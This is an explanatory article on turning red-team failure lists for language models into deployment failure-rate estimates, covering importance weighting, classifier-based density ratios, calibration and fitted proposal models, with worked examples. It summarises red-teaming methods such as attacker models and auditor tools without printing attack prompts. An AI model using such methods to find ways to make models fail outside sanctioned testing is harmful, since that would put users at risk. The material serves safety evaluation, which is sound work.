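# Importance weighting of red-team failures when the search has no known density

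## From a list of found failures to a failure rate

Importance weighting is a statistical technique for estimating an average over one population from a sample drawn from another. Each member of the sample counts for more than one if it is more common in the population of interest than in the sample's source, and for less than one if it is less common. The technique suits rare events. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the failure of an insurance company and electrical blackouts as examples.

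Red-teaming a language model produces a lopsided sample of its inputs. People or other language models search for prompts on which the model fails, for instance by insulting the user or giving dangerous instructions. The search yields a list of failures and an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a failure. Both differ from the failure rate, which is the probability that the model fails on an input from the target distribution. That distribution is the population of inputs in question, usually the prompts that real users send. Importance weighting could turn the search results into an estimate of the failure rate if the red team knew how likely its search was to produce each prompt, but for most searches nobody knows this probability.

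Engineers who test driverless cars and aircraft collision-avoidance systems treat finding failures and measuring their frequency as separate tasks. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks. Falsification looks for any disturbance that makes the system fail, most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability in the real environment, and failure probability estimation, which they connect with certification, estimates how likely the system is to fail. Red-teaming as usually practised is falsification. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, make the same distinction for language models, since finding a prompt that produces a failure does not show how often that failure happens.

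The failure rate matters because deployed models answer many queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures in deployment as the number of queries times the failure rate, assuming independent queries and fixed conditions. A service that answers ten million prompts a day with a failure rate of 0.000725 should expect about 7,250 failures a day. That number also depends on the definition of failure, which in that paper ranges from only harmful answers to any answer that is harmful, non-refusing or garbled.

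An attack success rate cannot go into that formula, because it depends on the search as well as the model. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Half a million questions from a pretrained question-writer drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. After the team used reinforcement learning to train the question-writer to provoke such replies, the rate for the same chatbot passed 40% in the most aggressive setting, where 78% of the questions contained the same word. More generally, an observed harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*).

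### The identity and its two estimators

Write p(x) for the probability of prompt x under the target distribution, and q(x) for its probability under the proposal distribution, the distribution from which the search in effect draws its prompts. Let f(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it does not (for a model that answers at random, f(x) is the probability of failing). The failure rate μ is the average of f under p. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

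μ = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

The right-hand side is an average under q. The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight, the factor by which a prompt from the search must be multiplied to count as a draw from the target. With n attempts x₁, …, xₙ from the search, the plain estimator is

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ),

and its expected value is exactly μ for any n. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, apply this identity to small language models, estimating output probabilities as low as one in a billion.

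Dividing by q(x) requires q(x) to be above zero, so the search must be able to produce every prompt that users send and on which the model fails. This condition is called overlap. A failure that the search cannot produce contributes to μ but never to the estimate.

Often one can compute the weights only up to an unknown constant. The self-normalised estimator gets round this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

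Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ).

Any constant factor in the weights cancels between the numerator and denominator. Whiteley notes in *Importance Sampling* that the weights average 1 under q, so with true weights the denominator is near n anyway. Self-normalising has two drawbacks. The estimate is a ratio of two random quantities, so it is slightly biased in a finite sample, though the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Owen points out that it also requires a stronger form of overlap, with q(x) above zero wherever p(x) is, even for prompts on which the model never fails, since those prompts belong in the denominator.

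### Four kinds of prompt

Suppose prompts come in four kinds, ranging from A, everyday requests, to D, prompts people hardly ever write outside a test. Within each kind, every prompt is equally likely to make the model fail, whether a user or the red team wrote it.

| Kind | Target share | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate | Search share | Weight | Expected failures in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
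| A | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.000090 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.000090 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.0099 | 0.05 | 0.000495 | 0.40 | 0.02475 | 20 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.000050 | 0.40 | 0.00025 | 200 |

The contributions add up to a true failure rate of 0.000725, or one prompt in about 1,380. The attack success rate is 22%, some 300 times higher. The list of failures is also a poor guide to which kinds users encounter most. About 91% of the failures the red team finds are of kind D, but kind D makes up only 7% of the failures users encounter, while kind C makes up 68%.

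A typical run of 1,000 attempts contains about 20 failures of kind C, 200 of kind D and none of kind A or B. With the exact weights, the weighted sum is 20 × 0.02475 + 200 × 0.00025 = 0.545, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.000545. This is three-quarters of the true rate, whereas the unweighted estimate was 300 times too high.

The missing quarter comes from runs that contain rarer failures. About one run in seven contains a failure of kind B, which adds 0.0006 to the estimate. About one run in 200 contains a failure of kind A, which adds 18/1,000 = 0.018 and leaves the estimate at more than 25 times the true rate. The average over infinitely many runs is exactly 0.000725, as the identity implies. But a red team has only one run, and its estimate will usually be somewhat low and very occasionally far too high.

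In this example, the standard deviation of the weighted estimate is about 0.0013, against 0.00085 for the fraction of failures in 1,000 prompts picked at random from real use. Even with perfectly known weights, the red team's estimate is noisier than one from a random sample of the same size, because the search spent a twentieth of its effort on the kind of prompt that makes up nine-tenths of use. According to Owen, the best proposal distribution for estimating a failure rate is proportional to p(x)f(x), so it would produce only failures, in the proportions in which users meet them. Rewarding red-team members for the number of failures they find gives them no reason to come near those proportions.

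Self-normalising adds a little noise. The number of kind-A attempts varies by about 7 around 50, and each has a weight of 18, so the sum of the weights is commonly between 875 and 1,125. This shifts the estimate by about an eighth. The stronger overlap condition matters much more. If the search never produced a kind-A prompt, the plain estimator would converge to 0.000635, missing only kind A's small contribution. The self-normalised estimator would converge to 0.00635, almost nine times too high, because its denominator would be missing nine-tenths of the target.

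Both formulas use all attempts, including those that did not break the model. Those attempts add nothing to the numerator, but they are needed to calculate the failure rate. Someone who receives only the 220 failures can compute the numerator, 0.545, but not the rate, which is 0.000545 if finding them took 1,000 attempts and 0.00000545 if it took 100,000. Self-normalising over the failures alone does not help, because the numerator and denominator are then the same sum and the estimate is 100% for every model.

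Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, kept the right sort of log. They released all 38,961 of their red team's attempts, each with the attacker's own rating of its success from 0 to 4. But at every turn the interface showed the attacker two replies and asked them to pick the more harmful one, which gave the model two chances to fail instead of the one an ordinary user gives it. Weighting the prompts can't correct for that, because the difference is in f.

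### Why most searches have no density

The example took q as given. For a real search, q(x) is the probability that the search produces exactly the prompt x. Statisticians call such a function a density, though the term is loose for text. Most searches are implicit proposals, meaning they produce prompts but give no way to compute q(x).

An attacker model can be an exception. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, sampling each from an explicit list of probabilities. The product of the chosen tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole prompt. If the operator gives the model fixed instructions, has it write without hidden reasoning, submits every prompt it writes, and can see the token probabilities the sampler used, then each attempt provides q(x) without extra work.

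The simplest search by Perez and colleagues comes close to this. They sampled questions independently from a pretrained model with one fixed instruction. At each step they drew only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so the correct q uses the rescaled probabilities and is zero for any question containing a token outside that set. They cut each text after its first question mark, which barely affects the calculation, because the product of token probabilities up to that point is still correct. They discarded texts without a question mark, which multiplies q by an unknown constant that the self-normalised estimator cancels. They also kept only unique questions, which is a more serious problem, because a question that the model wrote 500 times then appears once and the frequencies in the log no longer follow q.

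Human red teams are at the other extreme, with no density function q to evaluate. The 324 crowdworkers of Ganguli and colleagues chose their own topics, and about 50 of them wrote about 80% of the attacks. Most of the crowdworkers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations. The closest substitute for q would be a description of what those 50 people were inclined to try, and how often.

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and an attacker model of this type writes a hidden trace z before the prompt x. The probability of the prompt is then a sum over every trace that might have preceded it:

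q(x) = Σ q(z) q(x | z).

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, treat this sum as intractable for answers that follow a thinking trace, and it is also intractable for prompts. The trace z that preceded x gives only q(x | z), which is typically far above the average over traces, because a trace that ends in a plan for a particular prompt makes that prompt likely. Averaging q(x | z) over freshly sampled traces, as in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025), gives an estimate of the sum. But few fresh traces will lead anywhere near x, so the estimate q̂(x) is noisy. The weight has q(x) in its denominator, and the average of 1/q̂ exceeds 1/q when q̂ is unbiased but noisy, so the weights come out too large on average.

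Selection changes q again. Suppose the attacker writes n candidate prompts and a scoring program sends only the best. Under the formula from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), prompt x gets through with probability

F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ,

where F(x) is the chance that a single candidate scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The probability therefore depends on the rank of x's score among everything the attacker could have written. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the ratio to the unselected probability as nF(x)ⁿ⁻¹ when ties have no weight. With 16 candidates, selection makes a top-scoring prompt 16 times as likely as before and a middling one about 2,000 times less likely. Of all the obstacles this may be the mildest, since scoring a few thousand spare candidates gives a fair estimate of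 F, provided that the selection followed a fixed rule.

Rewriting loops are harder to correct for. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a tool in which an auditor model tests a target model through simulated conversations, includes a classifier that flags implausible messages and requests a rewrite before the target model sees them. Calculating the probability of a rewritten message requires summing over all the drafts that the classifier might have rejected. The conversations also start from 181 written scenarios chosen by hand, and Anthropic warns that absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could bring out a given behaviour, a frequency it calls "largely arbitrary".

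Searches also adapt to their results. One method from Perez and colleagues adds earlier questions to the attacker's prompt, favoring those that drew offensive replies. According to Anthropic, Petri's auditor adjusts to the target model's actions and can roll back a conversation to try again. Each attempt in such a search depends on the earlier ones and has its own proposal distribution, so there is no single q to put in the denominator.

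Sometimes the probabilities exist but the operator cannot see them, because companies that sell online access to models may withhold token probabilities. Users in the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message from OpenAI's interface, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though GPT-5.1 still returned some. According to OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, parameter support can differ for newer reasoning models. These obstacles tend to occur together. The published Petri results used two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, as auditors, and the full version also passed their messages through the realism filter and had them respond to the target at every turn.

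### Exact strings and kinds of prompt

The identity holds for exact strings, but the example applied it to kinds, which is a different calculation. An exact string has a minute probability under any distribution. Yang and colleagues count about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences for GPT-2 Small. The weight can still be an ordinary number. If p(x) is 10⁻⁴⁰ and q(x) is 10⁻³⁸, the weight is 0.01. But nobody can find such small probabilities by counting, because a string with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ will be absent from every log of user prompts, and so will nearly all of a red team's other strings.

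The weight of a kind of prompt is its share of the target distribution divided by its share of the search. Both shares come from labelling prompts by kind and counting them. A reference sample, meaning a random sample from the target distribution, of 10,000 prompts would include about 99 of kind C. It would include one of kind D on average, with a 37% chance of including none.

Weighting by kind is exact only if the search's prompts of each kind fail as often as users' prompts of that kind, as the example assumed. Real red-teamers polish their prompts, which can change how often they fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), rewording harmful queries shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Suppose that users' prompts of kind C fail 1% of the time and the red team's fail 5%. The true failure rate drops to 0.000329, but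 the weighted estimate still averages 0.000725, more than twice the true rate, and more attempts will not bring it down. Dividing prompts into finer kinds reduces this error but leaves fewer prompts of each kind to count.

The numerator, p(x), can also be hard to compute. Wu and Hilton chose target distributions in which every token is independent of the rest, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, so p(x) is a product of token probabilities and easy to compute. No population of users writes prompts like these. A developer could use a language model as the target distribution and compute p(x) from its token probabilities, but the resulting failure rate would describe that model's prompts, and would apply to users' prompts only so far as the model imitates them well. Developers usually have a log of users' prompts, which gives them samples from p but no formula for p(x).

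That rules out some otherwise attractive methods. *Black-Box Importance Sampling* (Liu and Lee, 2016) shows how to weight a sample from an unknown source by choosing the weights that make the sample best fit the target. The measure of fit uses the gradient of log p(x), so it requires a formula for the target (up to a constant) and continuous inputs, whereas text is discrete. The paper mentions two alternatives. One is to estimate q from the search's own output and divide by the estimate, but this still requires p(x). The other is to estimate the ratio p(x)/q(x) directly from samples of both p and q, without a formula for either.

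## Learning the weights with a classifier

Most of the obstacles to computing q(x) come from the search itself. Density-ratio estimation avoids them all by estimating p(x)/q(x) directly from samples. It needs only two sets of prompts, one from the search and one from the target distribution. A developer with a red-team log and a log of users' prompts already has both.

The method works for human red-teamers, attacker models, and any mixture of the two. It requires no token probabilities and no change to the search. A team can apply it to a finished exercise if the records include every attempt, even those that did not break the model.

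### From odds to weights

Put the two collections into one pool and label each prompt with its source. Suppose the pool holds m prompts from the reference sample and n from the search. Let c(x) be the probability that a prompt x, drawn at random from the pool, came from the reference sample. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = m p(x) / (n q(x)),

and rearranging gives the importance weight:

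w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = (n/m) · c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

A classifier trained to tell the two sources apart estimates c(x) if it minimizes log loss, whose expected value is lowest when the classifier outputs the true probability. The factor n/m corrects for the unequal sizes of the collections.

With 10,000 reference prompts and 1,000 attempts, the four kinds of prompt from the earlier example come out as follows.

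| Kind | Reference prompts | Search prompts | c | Odds | Odds × n/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 50 | 0.9945 | 180 | 18 |
| B | 900 | 150 | 0.857 | 6 | 0.6 |
| C | 99 | 400 | 0.198 | 0.2475 | 0.02475 |
| D | 1 | 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |

The last column reproduces the exact weights. Without the correction, every weight and the plain estimate would be ten times too large, but the self-normalised estimate would not change.

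A real classifier works from the text, or from an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text's content. Each prompt's weight should come from a classifier that did not train on that prompt. For example, the pool can be split into five equal parts, with each part weighted by a classifier trained on the other four. Otherwise a large classifier can memorise the search's prompts and give them all weights near zero. Both collections also need the same preparation. If the red team's tool strips line breaks and the user log keeps them, the classifier can separate the two on line breaks alone, and the weights will reflect how the software formats the text.

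Some methods fit the ratio directly, without a classifier. KLIEP (Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) chooses the weights that bring the search distribution closest to the reference sample in KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. uLSIF (unconstrained least-squares importance fitting) minimises the squared error between the fitted ratio and the true one. Both use the same two samples and depend on the same assumptions as the classifier.

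### The first tests, on generative models

Statisticians had long known that classifier odds give density ratios. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019) used them to correct the output of generative models. This problem has the same form as the red team's. The researcher wants an average over real data but has samples from a generator, which differ from real data and whose probability often can't be computed.

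In their most informative experiments, the true reward was known. They used a learned simulator to predict how much reward a control policy would earn in three simulated robot tasks. They then trained a classifier to separate real movements from predicted ones and weighted the predicted runs by the classifier's odds that their movements were real. For a swimming robot, the true reward was 36.7, and weighting lowered the estimate from 100.4 to 25.7. For a humanoid learning to stand up, the true reward was 14,170, and weighting raised the estimate from 8,417 to 9,372, still a third too low. Across the three tasks, weighting halved the typical error.

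The gains were smaller on images. Grover and colleagues compared three standard quality scores for generated images with the scores that real images get. Weighting closed an average of 23% of the gap for one image generator and 13% for another. The weighted scores still differed from those of real images by far more than sampling error, and they conclude that the method reduces bias but does not eliminate it.

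None of these corrections changed an estimate by more than a factor of about four, but getting from the example's attack success rate of 22% to its failure rate of 0.07% requires a factor of about 300.

### Calibration, clipping and flattening

A classifier's accuracy is the share of prompts it assigns to the correct source. In the example, the most accurate classifier assigns kinds A and B to the reference sample and kinds C and D to the search, with 97% accuracy. Suppose another classifier gives kind C a probability of 0.45 of coming from the reference sample, instead of 0.198. Both numbers are below one half, so the accuracy is still 97%. But the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.82, the weight of kind C more than triples, and the estimated failure rate averages 0.0019, which is 2.6 times the true rate.

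The weights depend on the classifier's calibration. When a calibrated classifier gives prompts a probability of 0.2, one in five of them comes from the reference sample. Small errors distort the weights most when the probability is near 0 or 1. Moving a probability from 0.990 to 0.995, or from 0.0025 to 0.005, roughly doubles the weight without changing the classifier's accuracy.

Grover and colleagues found their classifiers well calibrated without any adjustment. They checked by sorting held-out samples into ten bins by predicted probability, but ten bins are too coarse for red-team prompts. If the bins have equal width, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.1 and contains all of kind D. A classifier that gave kind D a probability of 0.02 would look nearly perfect on a plot of these bins, yet its weight for kind D would be eight times too large.

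A useful classifier must be calibrated and must also respond to the features that correlate with failure. A classifier that ignores the text and gives every prompt a probability of 10/11, the reference sample's share of the pool, is perfectly calibrated, but all its weights equal 1, so the estimated failure rate is the attack success rate.

Even good weights can vary so much that a few prompts dominate the estimate, so analysts often modify them to reduce the variance. Clipping usually means capping large weights, but Grover and colleagues use the word for setting a minimum on small ones. They also try flattening, which raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1 and so pulls all of them towards 1. These changes have very different effects when applied to the exact weights of the example, with 1,000 attempts and the plain estimator.

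| Treatment of the weights | Average estimate | Relative to the true rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000725 | 1 | 0.0013 |
| Cap at 1 | 0.00064 | 0.88 | 0.00027 |
| Flattening (square root) | 0.0064 | 8.9 | 0.0008 |
| Floor at 0.1 | 0.022 | 31 | 0.0018 |

The cap works well here. It cuts the standard deviation to a fifth and lowers the estimate by 12%. Flattening and the floor do badly because nearly all the failures a red team finds have tiny weights, and both treatments increase those weights. The cap is safe only because kind A, whose weight it reduces from 18 to 1, rarely fails. If kind A failed once in 1,000 prompts instead of once in 10,000, the true rate would be 0.0015 and the capped estimate would average 0.0007. A red team that made 50 attempts of kind A would have almost no chance of noticing the higher failure rate.

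Grover and colleagues measured the same trade-off on statistics of generated images. For one generator, the plain estimator with learned weights had an average bias of 0.136, compared with 0.033 without weighting. The self-normalised estimator reduced the bias to 0.024, but its variance was about 30 times that of the unweighted average. For the other generator, flattening the weights heavily, with a power of 0.25, gave the lowest bias. Self-normalisation probably helps because learned weights, unlike true ones, need not average 1 over the search's samples, and dividing by their sum removes any error they all share. Self-normalisation worked best across the paper's experiments and is a sensible default for learned weights, as long as the search covers ordinary prompts well enough for the sum of the weights to be accurate.

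### Weights on text

*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language. A language model wrote 40-token continuations of 120-token passages, and a classifier learned to separate them from the human originals. The classifier's odds that a continuation was human served as weights on the language model's output. On news articles, weighting lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts human text, from 17.6 to about 14.6. An ordinary language model with more parameters than the original model and the classifier combined reached only 15.7. Human judges preferred the weighted output in 56% of comparisons. Classifier weights on text can therefore carry information about the target distribution.

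Deng and colleagues also explain that if the generated text is poor, the classifier can tell it from human text by learning only the generator's flaws. The weights then do little more than downweight the worst samples. The researchers expect the method to work only where the generator is already strong and could plausibly have written the human text.

Red-team prompts often break both conditions. Attacker models have a distinctive style that classifiers are good at recognising. Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, found that they could reliably tell generated passages from human ones when they trained the classifier on the generator's own corpus, and that larger classifiers and longer passages made the task easier. A strong classifier given the full text of an attacker model's prompts may score nearly all of them close to zero. This leaves a density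 chasm, a gap between the distributions so wide that the ratio estimate becomes unreliable. The analyst can hide the style by giving the classifier only topics or a compressed embedding. That is harmless if style has no effect on whether the target model fails, but for red-team prompts it often does.

*Fisher Random Walk* comes closest to a test on prompts for language models. In it, Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025) compared five language models on 100 exam questions in each of five medical and biological topics, with GPT-4 judging which of two answers was better. They then tested whether comparisons on one topic, after weighting, could predict those on another. They reduced each question's embedding to six numbers and estimated the density ratio with a relative of uLSIF. Clinical-knowledge questions weighted to resemble college medicine gave nearly the same significant differences between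 models as the college-medicine questions themselves. The results differed noticeably from those on the medical-genetics questions when the clinical-knowledge questions were weighted to resemble that topic. A plot of the embeddings had shown that clinical knowledge overlapped heavily with college medicine and much less with genetics.

That experiment is valuable because it checked its estimates against measured results, but it used ordinary exam questions and comparisons between models. None of these studies weighted red-team prompts, and none compared a weighted estimate with a measured failure rate. Such a comparison would be feasible for a model that fails often enough. At the example's failure rate, 100,000 random user prompts would produce about 72 failures, enough to estimate the true rate to within roughly 12%. A team could then check the weighted estimate against that measured rate.

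### Prompts chosen because they fail

Weighting by kind is exact only if, within each kind, the search's prompts fail as often as users' prompts. The same condition applies to a classifier that works from features, because it gives the same weight to all prompts with the same features.

Call such a group a feature cell. Let cell k have share p_k of the target distribution and q_k of the search. Let r_k be the failure rate of users' prompts in the cell, and s_k the failure rate of the search's prompts there. A perfect classifier gives every prompt in the cell the weight p_k/q_k, and the weighted estimate averages

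Σ q_k · (p_k/q_k) · s_k = Σ p_k s_k.

The true failure rate is Σ p_k r_k. The bias is therefore

Σ p_k (s_k − r_k).

Neither a larger reference sample nor better calibration reduces it.

Red-teamers look for prompts that fail, so s_k will usually exceed r_k. Suppose the kind C prompts they choose fail at a rate of 0.25, while the rate for kind C as a whole is 0.05. The target share of kind C is 0.0099, so the bias is 0.0099 × 0.20 = 0.00198. The estimate becomes 0.0027, or 3.7 times the true value, even though every weight in the table is correct for its kind.

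The bias also equals the negative of the covariance between a string's exact weight and failure within a cell, averaged over the search's cells. The estimate is therefore too high if the prompts that break the model are ones that users write less often than other prompts in the same cell.

Finer features reduce this covariance. Suppose kind C contains plain prompts, which fail 4% of the time, and elaborately worded ones, which fail 44% of the time. If 2.5% of users' kind-C prompts are elaborate, compared with 52.5% of the red team's, the overall failure rates are 0.05 and 0.25, as before. A classifier that distinguishes the two wordings gives elaborate prompts a weight of 0.0012 and plain ones 0.051, and the bias disappears. But a reference sample of 10,000 contains only two or three elaborate prompts of kind C, so there is very little data for estimating their weight.

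Survey statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades, because people who volunteer for a study differ from the population. They fit a classifier to the volunteers and a properly drawn reference survey, and call the resulting weights pseudo-weights. Wang, Valliant and Li (2020), in *Adjusted Logistic Propensity Weighting Methods for Population Inference*, state that for these weights to work, taking part must be unrelated to the outcome, given the recorded characteristics. This is the survey version of the requirement that s_k equal r_k.

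Wang and colleagues tested five versions of the method on a case with a known answer. They took 20,050 participants in a US health survey that had deliberately over-represented some groups, and treated the participants as volunteers by ignoring the survey's design. A second national survey of 19,738 adults served as the reference. Death records covered both groups, so they could compare 15-year death rates. Their classifier used age, sex, ethnicity, region, income, education, smoking, weight, self-reported health and a few other characteristics. For cancer deaths, the unweighted rate was 25% too high, and weighting reduced the error to about 3% or less. For deaths from heart disease, the unweighted rate was 134% too high, and the weighted rate was still 43% to 58% too high.

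Each version used the same weights for both causes of death, but whether they worked depended on the cause. The paper suggests that the classifier lacked some variable that predicts both heart disease and presence in the sample. For a red team, one set of weights could similarly give an accurate failure rate for insults and an inaccurate one for dangerous instructions.

In *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) replaced logistic regression with a more flexible classifier, boosted decision trees, which can pick up complicated combinations of characteristics. They tuned the trees for how closely the weighted volunteers matched the reference sample, not for classification accuracy. In simulations where people joined the sample for complex reasons, the trees' mean squared error was less than a quarter of the comparable logistic method's. Where the reasons were simple, it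 was nearly twice the logistic method's. On the same health surveys, trees gave the smallest bias for most causes of death, but every method left a large bias for diabetes. Liu and colleagues again suspect missing variables, which a more flexible classifier cannot correct for.

Red-teamers choose their prompts because of the outcome they expect, whereas the volunteers in these surveys did not join because of how they would later die. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, a paper on language models that stand in for consumers in market research, Tigre and Souto (2026) distinguish having the wrong people in a panel from getting the wrong answers out of the right people. Classifier weights can correct the first problem but not the second. Weighting helps if a panel has too many young urban shoppers, but if the simulated shoppers are also keener to buy than real ones of the same age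 and place, that error remains.

Tigre and Souto also simulated surveys in which people's willingness to respond depended on their answer. Their estimator was doubly robust, meaning that it combined weights with a model of the outcome and could tolerate an error in either one. Its bias was below 0.03 when its assumptions held, but rose to about 0.23 when response depended on the answer. In that case, its 95% intervals contained the true value in at most 0.2% of runs. A red team would be better off without such intervals, because they would give it high confidence in a wrong number.

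### Why not simply run the reference sample?

The classifier can estimate how common the failing prompts are in real use only if its reference sample contains similar prompts. But a developer with such a sample could run the model on it and count the failures, which would give the failure rate directly, without a classifier, calibration or any assumption about feature cells.

This objection is strong in the example. Running the model on all 10,000 reference prompts would produce about seven failures and an estimate with a standard error of 0.00027. The best weighted estimate in the table above, which uses a cap and perfect weights, also has a standard deviation of 0.00027, but it is biased, and learned weights would do worse.

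The weighted estimate, however, uses only 1,000 runs, which is possible because passing prompts also help to estimate the ratio. The reference sample contains 99 prompts of kind C, but the model would fail on only about five of them. Counting those five failures would give kind C's contribution to the failure rate to within about 45%, while the 99 prompts give the share of kind C to within about 10%. The red team's 400 attempts of kind C include 20 failures, which gives the failure rate for that kind to within about 22%. Multiplying the share by this failure rate gives the contribution to within 24%, roughly half the error of counting.

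This advantage depends on how often the model fails within a kind. The reference sample holds 20 times as many prompts as failures for kind C, but only twice as many for kind D, where the model fails on half the prompts. With only one prompt of kind D expected in 10,000, neither approach gives a usable number for that kind. So the reply to the objection is good when the model fails occasionally on fairly common prompts, but weak when it fails almost every time on prompts that users hardly ever send, which is the sort of failure red teams are best at finding.

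Weighting can also require fewer model runs and less grading than counting failures in the reference sample. Prompts are easy to collect from a log, but running a large model on them takes computing time, and grading the answers may take expert reviewers. The weights depend on the prompts and not on the model, so a developer can reuse them across versions. Testing ten versions on a fixed set of 1,000 red-team prompts takes 10,000 runs, whereas running the full reference sample of 10,000 prompts each time takes 100,000. But a company that already stores the current model's answers only has to grade them, and an automatic grader may make grading 10,000 answers inexpensive. For that company, counting is the better choice at the example's failure rate.

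As a middle course, the developer can run the model on only the 99 reference prompts of kind C. If users' prompts fail at the rate the example assumed, about five will fail. If they fail as often as the red team's hand-picked prompts, at a rate of 0.25, about 25 will. Ninety-nine runs are enough to distinguish these cases and so determine whether the estimate of 0.0027 is nearly four times too high.

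## Fitting a language model to the red team's prompts

The classifier estimates the ratio p(x)/q(x) but leaves both distributions unknown. A red team can instead estimate q(x) by training a language model on the prompts its search produced. This fitted proposal model assigns a probability to every possible string, which the red team can use in place of the unknown q(x).

### From two log-likelihoods to a weight

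The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside part of the log and fine-tune a pretrained language model on the rest, including the attempts that did not break the target model.
2. Score each held-out prompt by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, log q̂(x) = Σ log q̂(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁).
3. Score the same prompt under a model of the target distribution, usually the same pretrained model fine-tuned on users' prompts. This gives log p̂(x).
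4. Exponentiate the difference: ŵ(x) = exp(log p̂(x) − log q̂(x)).

A prompt with a log-likelihood of −190 under the user model and −185 under the search model gets a weight of e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. Both log-likelihoods must include the end-of-text token. Without it, they give the probability that a prompt begins with this text, which is higher than the probability of the exact prompt.

Because the fitted density is explicit and its probabilities add up to 1, the plain estimator needs no unknown constant. People can also inspect the fit by drawing 200 samples from q̂ and reading them next to real red-team prompts, or by scoring users' prompts under q̂ to see which kinds the search rarely produces. A company with five products can fit q̂ once and pair it with five target models, whereas a classifier needs retraining for each pair.

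The method also handles hidden reasoning, because a model trained only on finished prompts directly learns each prompt's probability summed over reasoning traces. It handles best-of-n selection and rewriting loops in the same way, provided that the procedure stays fixed and does not react to earlier results. The method is best suited to such an attacker, because the operator can generate a million extra prompts to train q̂ without running the target model on them.

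### When an estimate beats the true density

Importance weighting can be more accurate with an estimate of q than with q itself, even when q is known. In *Importance Sampling Via the Estimated Sampler*, Henmi, Yoshida and Eguchi (2007) showed that when the sampling distribution belongs to a parametric family, weights based on its maximum-likelihood estimate give a lower asymptotic variance (the variance in large samples) than weights based on the true distribution.

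The four kinds of prompt from the earlier example show why. Suppose a run of 1,000 attempts contains 440 of kind D instead of the expected 400, and half of them fail. The true weight of 0.00025 gives kind D a contribution of 0.000055, which is 10% too high. Using the observed share of 0.44 as the estimate of q corrects for this chance excess by lowering the weight to 0.000227, which gives exactly the right contribution, 0.00005.

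Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, tested the idea on sequences of decisions. They studied off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to estimate how much reward another would earn. Text fits this scheme if each token counts as an action and the text before it as the situation. The search is then the recorded policy, and the users are the policy being evaluated.

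In a 4 × 4 grid world, estimating the recorded policy by counting actions lowered the mean squared error of every version of importance sampling tested. In a simulated system with linear dynamics, estimating the policy helped the plain estimator but made little difference to the self-normalised one. Tests on two simulated robots used neural networks, with 400 recorded runs for each robot. The error fell for both robots, but the drop was not statistically significant for one of them.

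Red-team prompts meet few of the conditions for the theoretical guarantee. The true q must belong to the model class, which is plausible if an attacker model with fixed instructions wrote the prompts, but not if a group of people did. The model must be fitted by maximum likelihood, whereas fine-tuning usually stops early to avoid memorisation. The same attempts must be used to fit q̂ and to compute the estimate. When Hanna and colleagues fitted the grid-world policy to separate data, the error was high in small samples and approached that of the true policy only as the data grew.

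The sample must also be large. In *When is the estimated propensity score better?*, Su, Mou and colleagues (2023) show that weights estimated by a logistic regression with d parameters outperform the true weights only if the number of observations is at least of order d². With fewer observations, bias can dominate. Ignoring constants, 1,000 attempts would support about 30 parameters, or about 100 with a bias correction that Su and colleagues propose. The rule may not carry over exactly to neural networks, but fine-tuning a language model typically adjusts millions of parameters.

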